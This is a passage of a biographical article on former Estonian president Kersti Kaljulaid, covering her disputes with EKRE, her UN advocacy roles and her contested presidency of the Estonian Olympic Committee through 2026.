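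The sharpest exchange came in October 2020, when Mart Helme, by then interior minister, was defending a planned referendum on marriage. He told the German broadcaster DW that he was not friendly to gay people and that they should go to Sweden (*Estonia president slams minister over homophobic comments*, DW, 2020). Kaljulaid wrote on Facebook that a minister with such views was unfit for the government, and she described EKRE's beliefs as based on "evil and hate", according to The Nomad Today. She could not dismiss him, because a president can change ministers only on the prime minister's proposal. Three days later the Supreme Court ruled on the pension law, and Helme's son Martin was on the winning side.

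EKRE's objection to her went beyond these incidents. Before the 2021 election, the party attacked what it called the "liberal democratic globalist agenda" of the leading candidates and named Kaljulaid and her predecessor, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, as earlier examples, according to ERR News' *EKRE may withdraw ballots from presidential election first voting round*. Kaljulaid treated equal rights as part of the constitutional order she had sworn to defend. EKRE regarded her views on equal rights as a political programme that was contrary to the Constitution, and therefore saw each of her interventions as partisan.

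### Putin and the Security Council

Kaljulaid met Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 18 April 2019, during a visit to open Estonia's renovated embassy. The two had spoken briefly in Paris the previous November, at a commemoration of the end of the First World War, where she told him that neighbours should talk and mentioned the embassy visit.

The plan drew criticism at home, partly because people accused Kaljulaid of disclosing too little about how it had come about. She rejected this accusation in The Baltic Course's *Estonian president re visit to Russia* (2019), again arguing that neighbours must communicate. Her argument justified having a conversation more than it answered the question about openness. The meeting did not mean that she had softened on Russia. When she took office, she had supported keeping sanctions until Moscow carried out the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, according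 to Hyndle-Hussein.

The visit took place during the last weeks of Estonia's campaign, led by Kaljulaid, for a seat on the United Nations Security Council. The Council's ten elected members serve two years and have no veto. The UN General Assembly elected Estonia in June 2019 for 2020–2021. Her website calls this a major victory and gives her the leading part in it. The OECD biography also says she led the campaign, but foreign policy belongs to the government under the Constitution, so she must have shared the work with ministers and diplomats. A president could add access to other heads of state, whose governments' votes Estonia needed.

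### The OECD bid and the missing second term

In 2020 the government, which still included EKRE, nominated Kaljulaid for Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy. She withdrew in January 2021, just after reaching the second round of interviews, saying that taking the post at the end of her first term, during the pandemic in Estonia, would not be the best solution.

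The withdrawal left her free to seek re-election, and for a while her prospects looked good. Ratas's government had just fallen, and Kaja Kallas had formed a coalition of the Reform and Centre parties with 59 seats. On 21 January the opposition Social Democrats promised to support Kaljulaid if she ran. Their votes and the coalition's would have taken her just past 68. But ERR News' *EKRE chairman* counted only the Reform Party and the Social Democrats, with 44 members between them, as her more likely supporters, and many in the Centre Party were considering Ratas for president.

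The coalition never adopted Kaljulaid as its candidate for a second term. In May, Estonia 200, a party then outside parliament, published an open letter urging Kallas to keep her as president (*Estonia 200 wants Kersti Kaljulaid to continue as president*, The Baltic Times, 2021). By June the government had become less keen on the idea and considered her too polarising. Kaljulaid later confirmed that she was willing to stand, but she did not find the 21 members of parliament needed to nominate her.

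Daily Baltic's *Ratas and Kallas backing paved way for Karis's election* (2026), a summary of an ERR retrospective, instead reports that she decided not to seek a second term. Asked on television why she would not run again, she replied that "good politics is homeless" and that the Riigikogu was not currently its home. The two versions may describe the same situation. A president cannot nominate herself, and her answer sounds as if she knew she lacked the votes. Saying that she decided not to run is therefore misleading if it implies that she had a nomination to turn down.

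The parties meanwhile considered several other candidates. On 17 August Alar Karis, director of the Estonian National Museum, said that Ratas had asked him to consider standing, and ten days later all 59 coalition members nominated him. Because each member may nominate only one candidate and EKRE's 19 members opposed Kaljulaid, only 23 members could still nominate her. About half of them belonged to Isamaa, whose secretary general said in ERR News' *Isamaa MP* that the party had not discussed supporting her.

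Karis won 63 votes on 30 August, five fewer than he needed, but the Riigikogu elected him the next day. Kaljulaid left office when he took the oath on 11 October 2021.

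## United Nations, foundation and Olympic roles since 2021

On 28 June 2021, before Kaljulaid's presidency ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her Global Advocate for Every Woman Every Child, a UN health initiative. Most of her posts since then have involved advising, persuading or raising money. The exception was the Estonian Olympic Committee (EOK), where she ran an organisation with its own staff and budget and needed the continued support of the members who had elected her.

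### Every Woman Every Child

The initiative aims to end preventable deaths of mothers, newborns and children by 2030 and to improve the health of women, children and adolescents (Root, 2021). Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, launched it in 2010.

Kaljulaid already knew the initiative well, because as president she had co-chaired its high-level steering group. She was the first person to serve as its Global Advocate, a post in which she spoke for it in her own name. The United Nations' appointment notice, *President Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia* (2021), lists her duties as raising awareness, pushing for faster action and delivering an annual report on progress. She served most of her two-year term after leaving the presidency.

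The notice mentions no budget and no authority over governments, so she had to rely on persuasion. She told Root she hoped to make neglect of women's and children's issues "more uncomfortable". In The Baltic Times' *Estonian president to become UN global advocate for rights of women, children*, she said that people generally knew the problems and their solutions, but that progress had been slow. She thought an advocate could start or speed up changes in narrower fields.

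Kaljulaid began with birth registration, a subject that suited her years of promoting Estonia's digital state as president. Children without a birth record may later have trouble proving their age, enrolling in school or getting health care, and a health ministry can't plan vaccinations properly for children missing from its records.

On 18 August 2021, three days after the Taliban took Kabul, Root reported in *How can European governments help?* that Kaljulaid still hoped women in Afghanistan could live safely. The Taliban later barred girls from secondary school and women from university.

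Her impact as advocate is hard to assess. Her website's *Kersti Kaljulaid CV 2026* lists the appointment but no results. Many governments and agencies work on birth registration, so even a clear improvement would be difficult to credit to one advocate.

### The panel on the teaching profession

In 2023 Guterres also appointed her to co-chair the High-Level Panel on the Teaching Profession with Paula-Mae Weekes, a former president of Trinidad and Tobago. He set up the panel after a UN summit on education in 2022. It was meant to propose ways to reduce the worldwide shortage of teachers and prepare teachers better, according to *President Kaljulaid to lead UN high-level panel on the teaching profession* on her website. Kaljulaid said that population change, the pandemic, climate change and wars had made education less available and teaching more complex.

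The panel had 18 members, and the International Labour Organization and UNESCO provided its secretariat, according to the Teacher Task Force's *Recommendations of the United Nations Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on the Teaching Profession*. Ministers, academics, employers' organisations, teachers, students and unions took part. The panel made 59 recommendations, on subjects including pay, job security, collective bargaining, technology and education funding, according to Education International's *Activating the recommendations for higher education* (2024).

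The panel's main argument was that countries will not find enough teachers unless they make teaching a better job. Weekes said in a United Nations press release that this required decent working conditions, competitive wages, a voice in decisions, and opportunities to develop and innovate. Teachers' unions had long wanted much the same, and the president of Education International, their worldwide federation, sat on the panel.

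Kaljulaid and Weekes could give ministers an agreed list of measures, but the recommendations do not bind any government, and each country's finance ministry would have to fund them. Better pay and more secure jobs cost money every year, and the countries with the worst shortages are often the least able to afford them.

### The foundation, the technology commission and advisory seats

Kaljulaid founded the President Kaljulaid Foundation in 2021, a non-governmental organisation and think tank that works to advance democracy, support vulnerable communities and help society deal with the effects of digitalisation. Taavi Linnamäe, one of her former presidential advisers, runs it.

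Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the foundation has also raised about €400,000 for Ukrainian causes, including education and journalism, according to her May 2026 CV. That averages a little under €100,000 a year, which is modest for a national fundraising effort, though useful to a school or small newsroom.

She also co-chaired the Global Tech Security Commission with Keith Krach, a former US under secretary of state. The Atlantic Council (a Washington think tank) and the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University created the commission to draw up a strategy for protecting democracies' technology from authoritarian states. Her May 2026 CV does not mention the commission.

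The CV does list five current seats on boards and advisory councils:

- Yalta European Strategy, a forum that holds international conferences on Ukraine's future
- the advisory council of GLOBSEC, a security think tank based in Bratislava
- the board of the Stockholm Environment Institute, a research organisation
- Microsoft's Technology & National Security Advisory Council
- the AI advisory board of Multiverse, a British education technology company

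Kaljulaid had joined the Multiverse board by September 2024, according to Via Baltica's news summary *Estonia: Former president wants to head Estonian Olympic Committee*. The summary also described her Microsoft seat as being on an "AI advisory board", but the council's name in her CV suggests a wider remit. The undated *Affiliations* list on her website also includes the Estonian Agrenska Foundation, which supports families of children with disabilities.

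### Election to the Olympic committee

The EOK had 123 members, including sports federations, regional sports organisations and Olympic champions, when they voted on whether to remove Kaljulaid. It sends Estonia's team to the Olympic Games and pays bonuses and monthly support to coaches. Its president works with an executive committee, and the general assembly of members elects both.

Kaljulaid announced in September 2024 that 25 members of the Estonian Olympic Committee (EOK) had nominated her for its presidency. She had never led a sports federation, but she wanted an Estonian on the International Olympic Committee (IOC), and as a former head of state she could bring useful contacts to that effort. Her opponents were Urmas Sõõrumaa, a businessman and the incumbent, and Erich Teigamägi, an EOK vice-president who also led the Estonian Athletics Association.

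The EOK's members voted on its leadership at three assemblies in less than two years:

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | President, first round | Kaljulaid 56, Sõõrumaa 40, Teigamägi 23 |
| 11 October 2024 | President, run-off | Kaljulaid 62, Sõõrumaa 57 |
| 27 April 2026 | No confidence in Kaljulaid | For 61, against 50, invalid 3 |
| 18 June 2026 | President | Teigamägi 79, Even Tudeberg 32 |

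Kaljulaid won the run-off with 62 votes, two more than she needed, according to ERR's *Kersti Kaljulaid elected next Estonian Olympic Committee president*. Nearly half the voters preferred the incumbent, Sõõrumaa, whom Teigamägi had backed after dropping out. If all 23 of Teigamägi's voters had followed him and nobody else had switched, Sõõrumaa would have won by 63 to 56.

Her vice-presidents were Gerd Kanter, the 2008 Olympic discus champion, and Tiit Pekk, a specialist in sports development. The new executive committee, listed by the Estonian Olympic Committee (2024), included two people who later opposed her: Erki Nool, the 2000 Olympic decathlon champion, and Mihhail Kõlvart, president of the taekwondo federation and a politician who was leading the Centre Party by 2026.

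As EOK president, Kaljulaid continued to speak out on political and moral questions. During the Winter Olympics in February 2026, the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych was disqualified after training in a helmet that showed people killed in the war. In the Estonian Olympic Committee's *EOK Condemns the Disqualification of Ukrainian Skeleton Athlete Vladyslav Heraskevych* (2026), Kaljulaid argued that commemorating dead compatriots was basic humanity, not a political act.

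### The Sildaru dispute

Henry Sildaru, aged 19, won Estonia's only medal at those Games, a silver in the freestyle skiing halfpipe. He was coached by his father, Tõnis Sildaru. The result drew Kaljulaid into a family conflict that had divided Estonian sport for years. Henry's older sister Kelly, an Olympic bronze medallist in 2022, had accused their father of physical abuse and of embezzling her money. He had already been cleared of assault, and the embezzlement case was still in court.

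Tõnis Sildaru also had no valid coaching certificate, so the EOK's rules did not automatically entitle him to the €35,000 bonus for a medallist's coach. The executive committee agreed unanimously to pay it. In Estonia News' *EOK head*, Kaljulaid said she had supported the payment because Henry had won silver and his father had coached him. "This is not a value judgment," she wrote. She added that the decision did not diminish Kelly's accusations, which were a matter for the court.

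Tõnis Sildaru was not satisfied with her explanation, and in March he accused her of a "personal crusade" against him, according to ERR's *Winter Olympic medalist coach and father*. He said he would return the bonus and give up his monthly coaching support. He also said he had completed the general studies for the certificate, but the specialised courses and exams had clashed with competitions.

The charge of a crusade has only limited support, since Kaljulaid had voted to pay him and publicly defended the payment. Her critics also claimed that she did not shake hands with either Sildaru at an event in Tallinn honouring them, and they accused the EOK of taking sides in the family dispute. Her defenders thought the EOK had a duty to consider athletes' welfare and uphold coaching standards, even when an athlete won a medal under a coach without a certificate.

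After Kaljulaid left the EOK, Harju County Court convicted Tõnis Sildaru of embezzling Kelly's assets while she was a minor. It gave him a two-year suspended sentence and ordered him to pay her €211,207, according to ERR's *Prosecutor*. He said he would take time to decide whether to appeal. The conviction supports Kaljulaid's view that the accusations belonged in court, but it doesn't settle whether the EOK treated him fairly as a coach.

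### The no-confidence vote

Heino Märks, a former head of sport in the Estonian Defence Forces, began collecting signatures against Kaljulaid in March 2026. He needed signatures from a tenth of the members to force an extraordinary assembly, and in early April he submitted 13, exactly enough. Nool also promised to sign, and said in ERR's *Decathlon legend pledges to sign no-confidence motion against Kersti Kaljulaid* that the EOK should unite sport rather than divide it.

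The critics objected to the EOK's financial management, its handling of coaching qualifications and Kaljulaid's leadership style. Sõõrumaa said Kaljulaid and her board were not neutral enough. Sven Nuutmann, president of the yachting union, said sport had never been so divided and that people no longer trusted the leadership to work in its interests.

In ERR's *Center Party leader*, Kõlvart objected more specifically to changes in the support system for young athletes, arguing that writing projects and doing publicity had begun to count for more than results. He also thought Kaljulaid did not understand elite sport and had imposed her own values on athletes.

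Kaljulaid replied that she had inherited the financial problems. The EOK had no chief financial officer when she arrived, and its financial management was so weak that she struggled to see how it had used its money. She said she had made the accounts clearer and the budget transparent, which would make a return to cronyism difficult. She also pointed to changes in coach education, a cut from four vice-presidents to two, and the election of the biathlete Johanna Talihärm to the IOC's Athletes' Commission. Talihärm's election gave Estonia the IOC member Kaljulaid had campaigned for, but Talihärm deserves much of the credit, because athletes at the Games choose the commission's elected members.

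The dispute over money is difficult to judge because Estonian World's *Kersti Kaljulaid ousted as Estonian Olympic Committee president after bitter revolt* gives her account of the finances in some detail but describes the complaint against her only in general terms. Her account is plausible, given her twelve years at the European Court of Auditors. But putting accounts in order does not by itself win over the federations whose money is under review, as Kaljulaid admitted after the vote. "I have been more of a manager and less of a leader," she said, adding that this had probably been fatal too.

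Some of her supporters thought the real objection was to her liberal views or to a woman leading sport. Jürgen Ligi, the finance minister, saw resistance to her efforts to bring more women into sports leadership. The sports journalist Ott Järvela also saw a clash of worldviews between Kaljulaid and opponents such as Nool, who was known for his conservative opinions. Kõlvart called such explanations clichés. Prejudice may have influenced some votes, but it cannot explain the whole revolt, because the complaints about athlete support and coaching rules concerned real decisions.

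Public opinion also leaned against her. In a survey reported in ERR's *Poll*, 42 per cent of respondents supported the no-confidence motion and 28 per cent opposed it. The Institute of Societal Studies, a conservative think tank, commissioned the survey from Norstat, which questioned 989 citizens a few days before the assembly. In a choice between only Nool and Kaljulaid for EOK president, 58 per cent picked Nool and 23 per cent picked Kaljulaid.

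On 27 April, 114 of the 123 members attended the assembly in Tallinn. The motion to remove Kaljulaid needed 58 votes, more than half of those present, and received 61. Märks had hoped for about 70. Fifty members backed her, 12 fewer than had voted for her in 2024. Madis Kallas, who had succeeded Teigamägi as president of the athletics association, opposed the motion and asked what its supporters wanted to change. They had not agreed on a replacement, and their complaints were so varied that the result does not show which one lost her the most votes.

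Kaljulaid said as she left that she had done nothing wrong and that values different from hers now prevailed in the Estonian Olympic Committee (EOK). Kanter took over temporarily, according to the EOK's *EOK Assembly ousts president Kersti Kaljulaid in no-confidence vote* (2026).

Teigamägi, who had come third in 2024, succeeded her after winning 79 of 111 votes on 18 June. The same assembly approved four vice-presidents, undoing one of the reforms Kaljulaid had listed in her defence. According to the Estonian Olympic Committee (2026), the new executive committee included Nool, Kõlvart and Talihärm.

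### Talk of a second presidency

On 7 May 2026, ten days after the vote, Prime Minister Kristen Michal of the Reform Party suggested that Kaljulaid could run for president of Estonia again that autumn. Eerik-Niiles Kross, a member of parliament from the same party, had raised the idea earlier that week. President Alar Karis did not appear to have the 68 Riigikogu votes he would need for re-election. Linnamäe said that no politician had discussed a presidential run with Kaljulaid, according to ERR's *PM floats Kersti Kaljulaid for presidential comeback*.

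Michal had defended her in a post the day before, calling her opponents in the EOK "mentally bitter old men" and "Uncle Heinos". "Uncle Heino" is an Estonian stereotype of an older man with outdated attitudes, and Heino was also Märks's first name. Kõlvart called the remarks insulting, and they were unlikely to help a candidate who would need votes from several parties.

Many in Michal's own party were doubtful. In ERR's *Reform Party MPs doubt Kaljulaid's election as President*, Meelis Kiili, a retired officer, said he would not vote for her because he did not think she could unite people. Valdo Randpere objected mainly to her meeting with Vladimir Putin in 2019. He expected half the Reform Party's members to oppose her and thought she could get at most 40 votes. Annely Akkermann, a former finance minister, would have voted for her but was not sure that enough others would. Hanah Lahe, the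 youngest member of the Riigikogu, also supported her but thought the Social Democrats preferred Marina Kaljurand.

Randpere also described how Kaljulaid had become a candidate in 2016. He said that the parties had agreed on the diplomat Jüri Luik until Leo Kunnas, a retired officer close to EKRE, objected to decisions from Luik's time as defence minister. If he remembered correctly, EKRE, which became Kaljulaid's fiercest opponent, then helped open the way for her by blocking Luik, and Eiki Nestor, the speaker, proposed her.

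She had little public support for a return. In a Norstat poll that May for the Institute of Societal Studies, reported by Via Baltica, 5.1 per cent of respondents chose her as their preferred next president, against 39.1 per cent for Karis. In a direct contest, 70 per cent preferred Karis and 15 per cent Kaljulaid. The public does not elect the president, however, and Karis lacked a majority in the Riigikogu despite his popularity.

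The Reform Party instead backed Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, who had agreed with Kaljulaid in 2020 that the pension law was unconstitutional. Michal thought Madise could win votes from both liberals and conservatives, according to ERR's *Michal*. The Riigikogu elected Madise in the first round on 2 September 2026 with 71 votes, according to Valimised.ee's *Election of the President of the Republic*. She took office on 12 October.

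In November the Estonian government announced that it would close all land border crossings with Russia from 1 December, after an attempted arson attack on the defence company Threod Systems that it blamed on Russian intelligence, according to Meduza's *Why is Estonia closing its border with Russia?* (2026). Kaljulaid told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that she felt sorry for people with family on both sides, but that Putin was responsible for the closure. Asked about her 2019 meeting with him, she repeated that neighbours should stay in contact and said the meeting had not necessarily been meant to achieve specific results, according to Daily Baltic's *Kaljulaid says Putin's actions forced Estonia to close eastern border* (2026).
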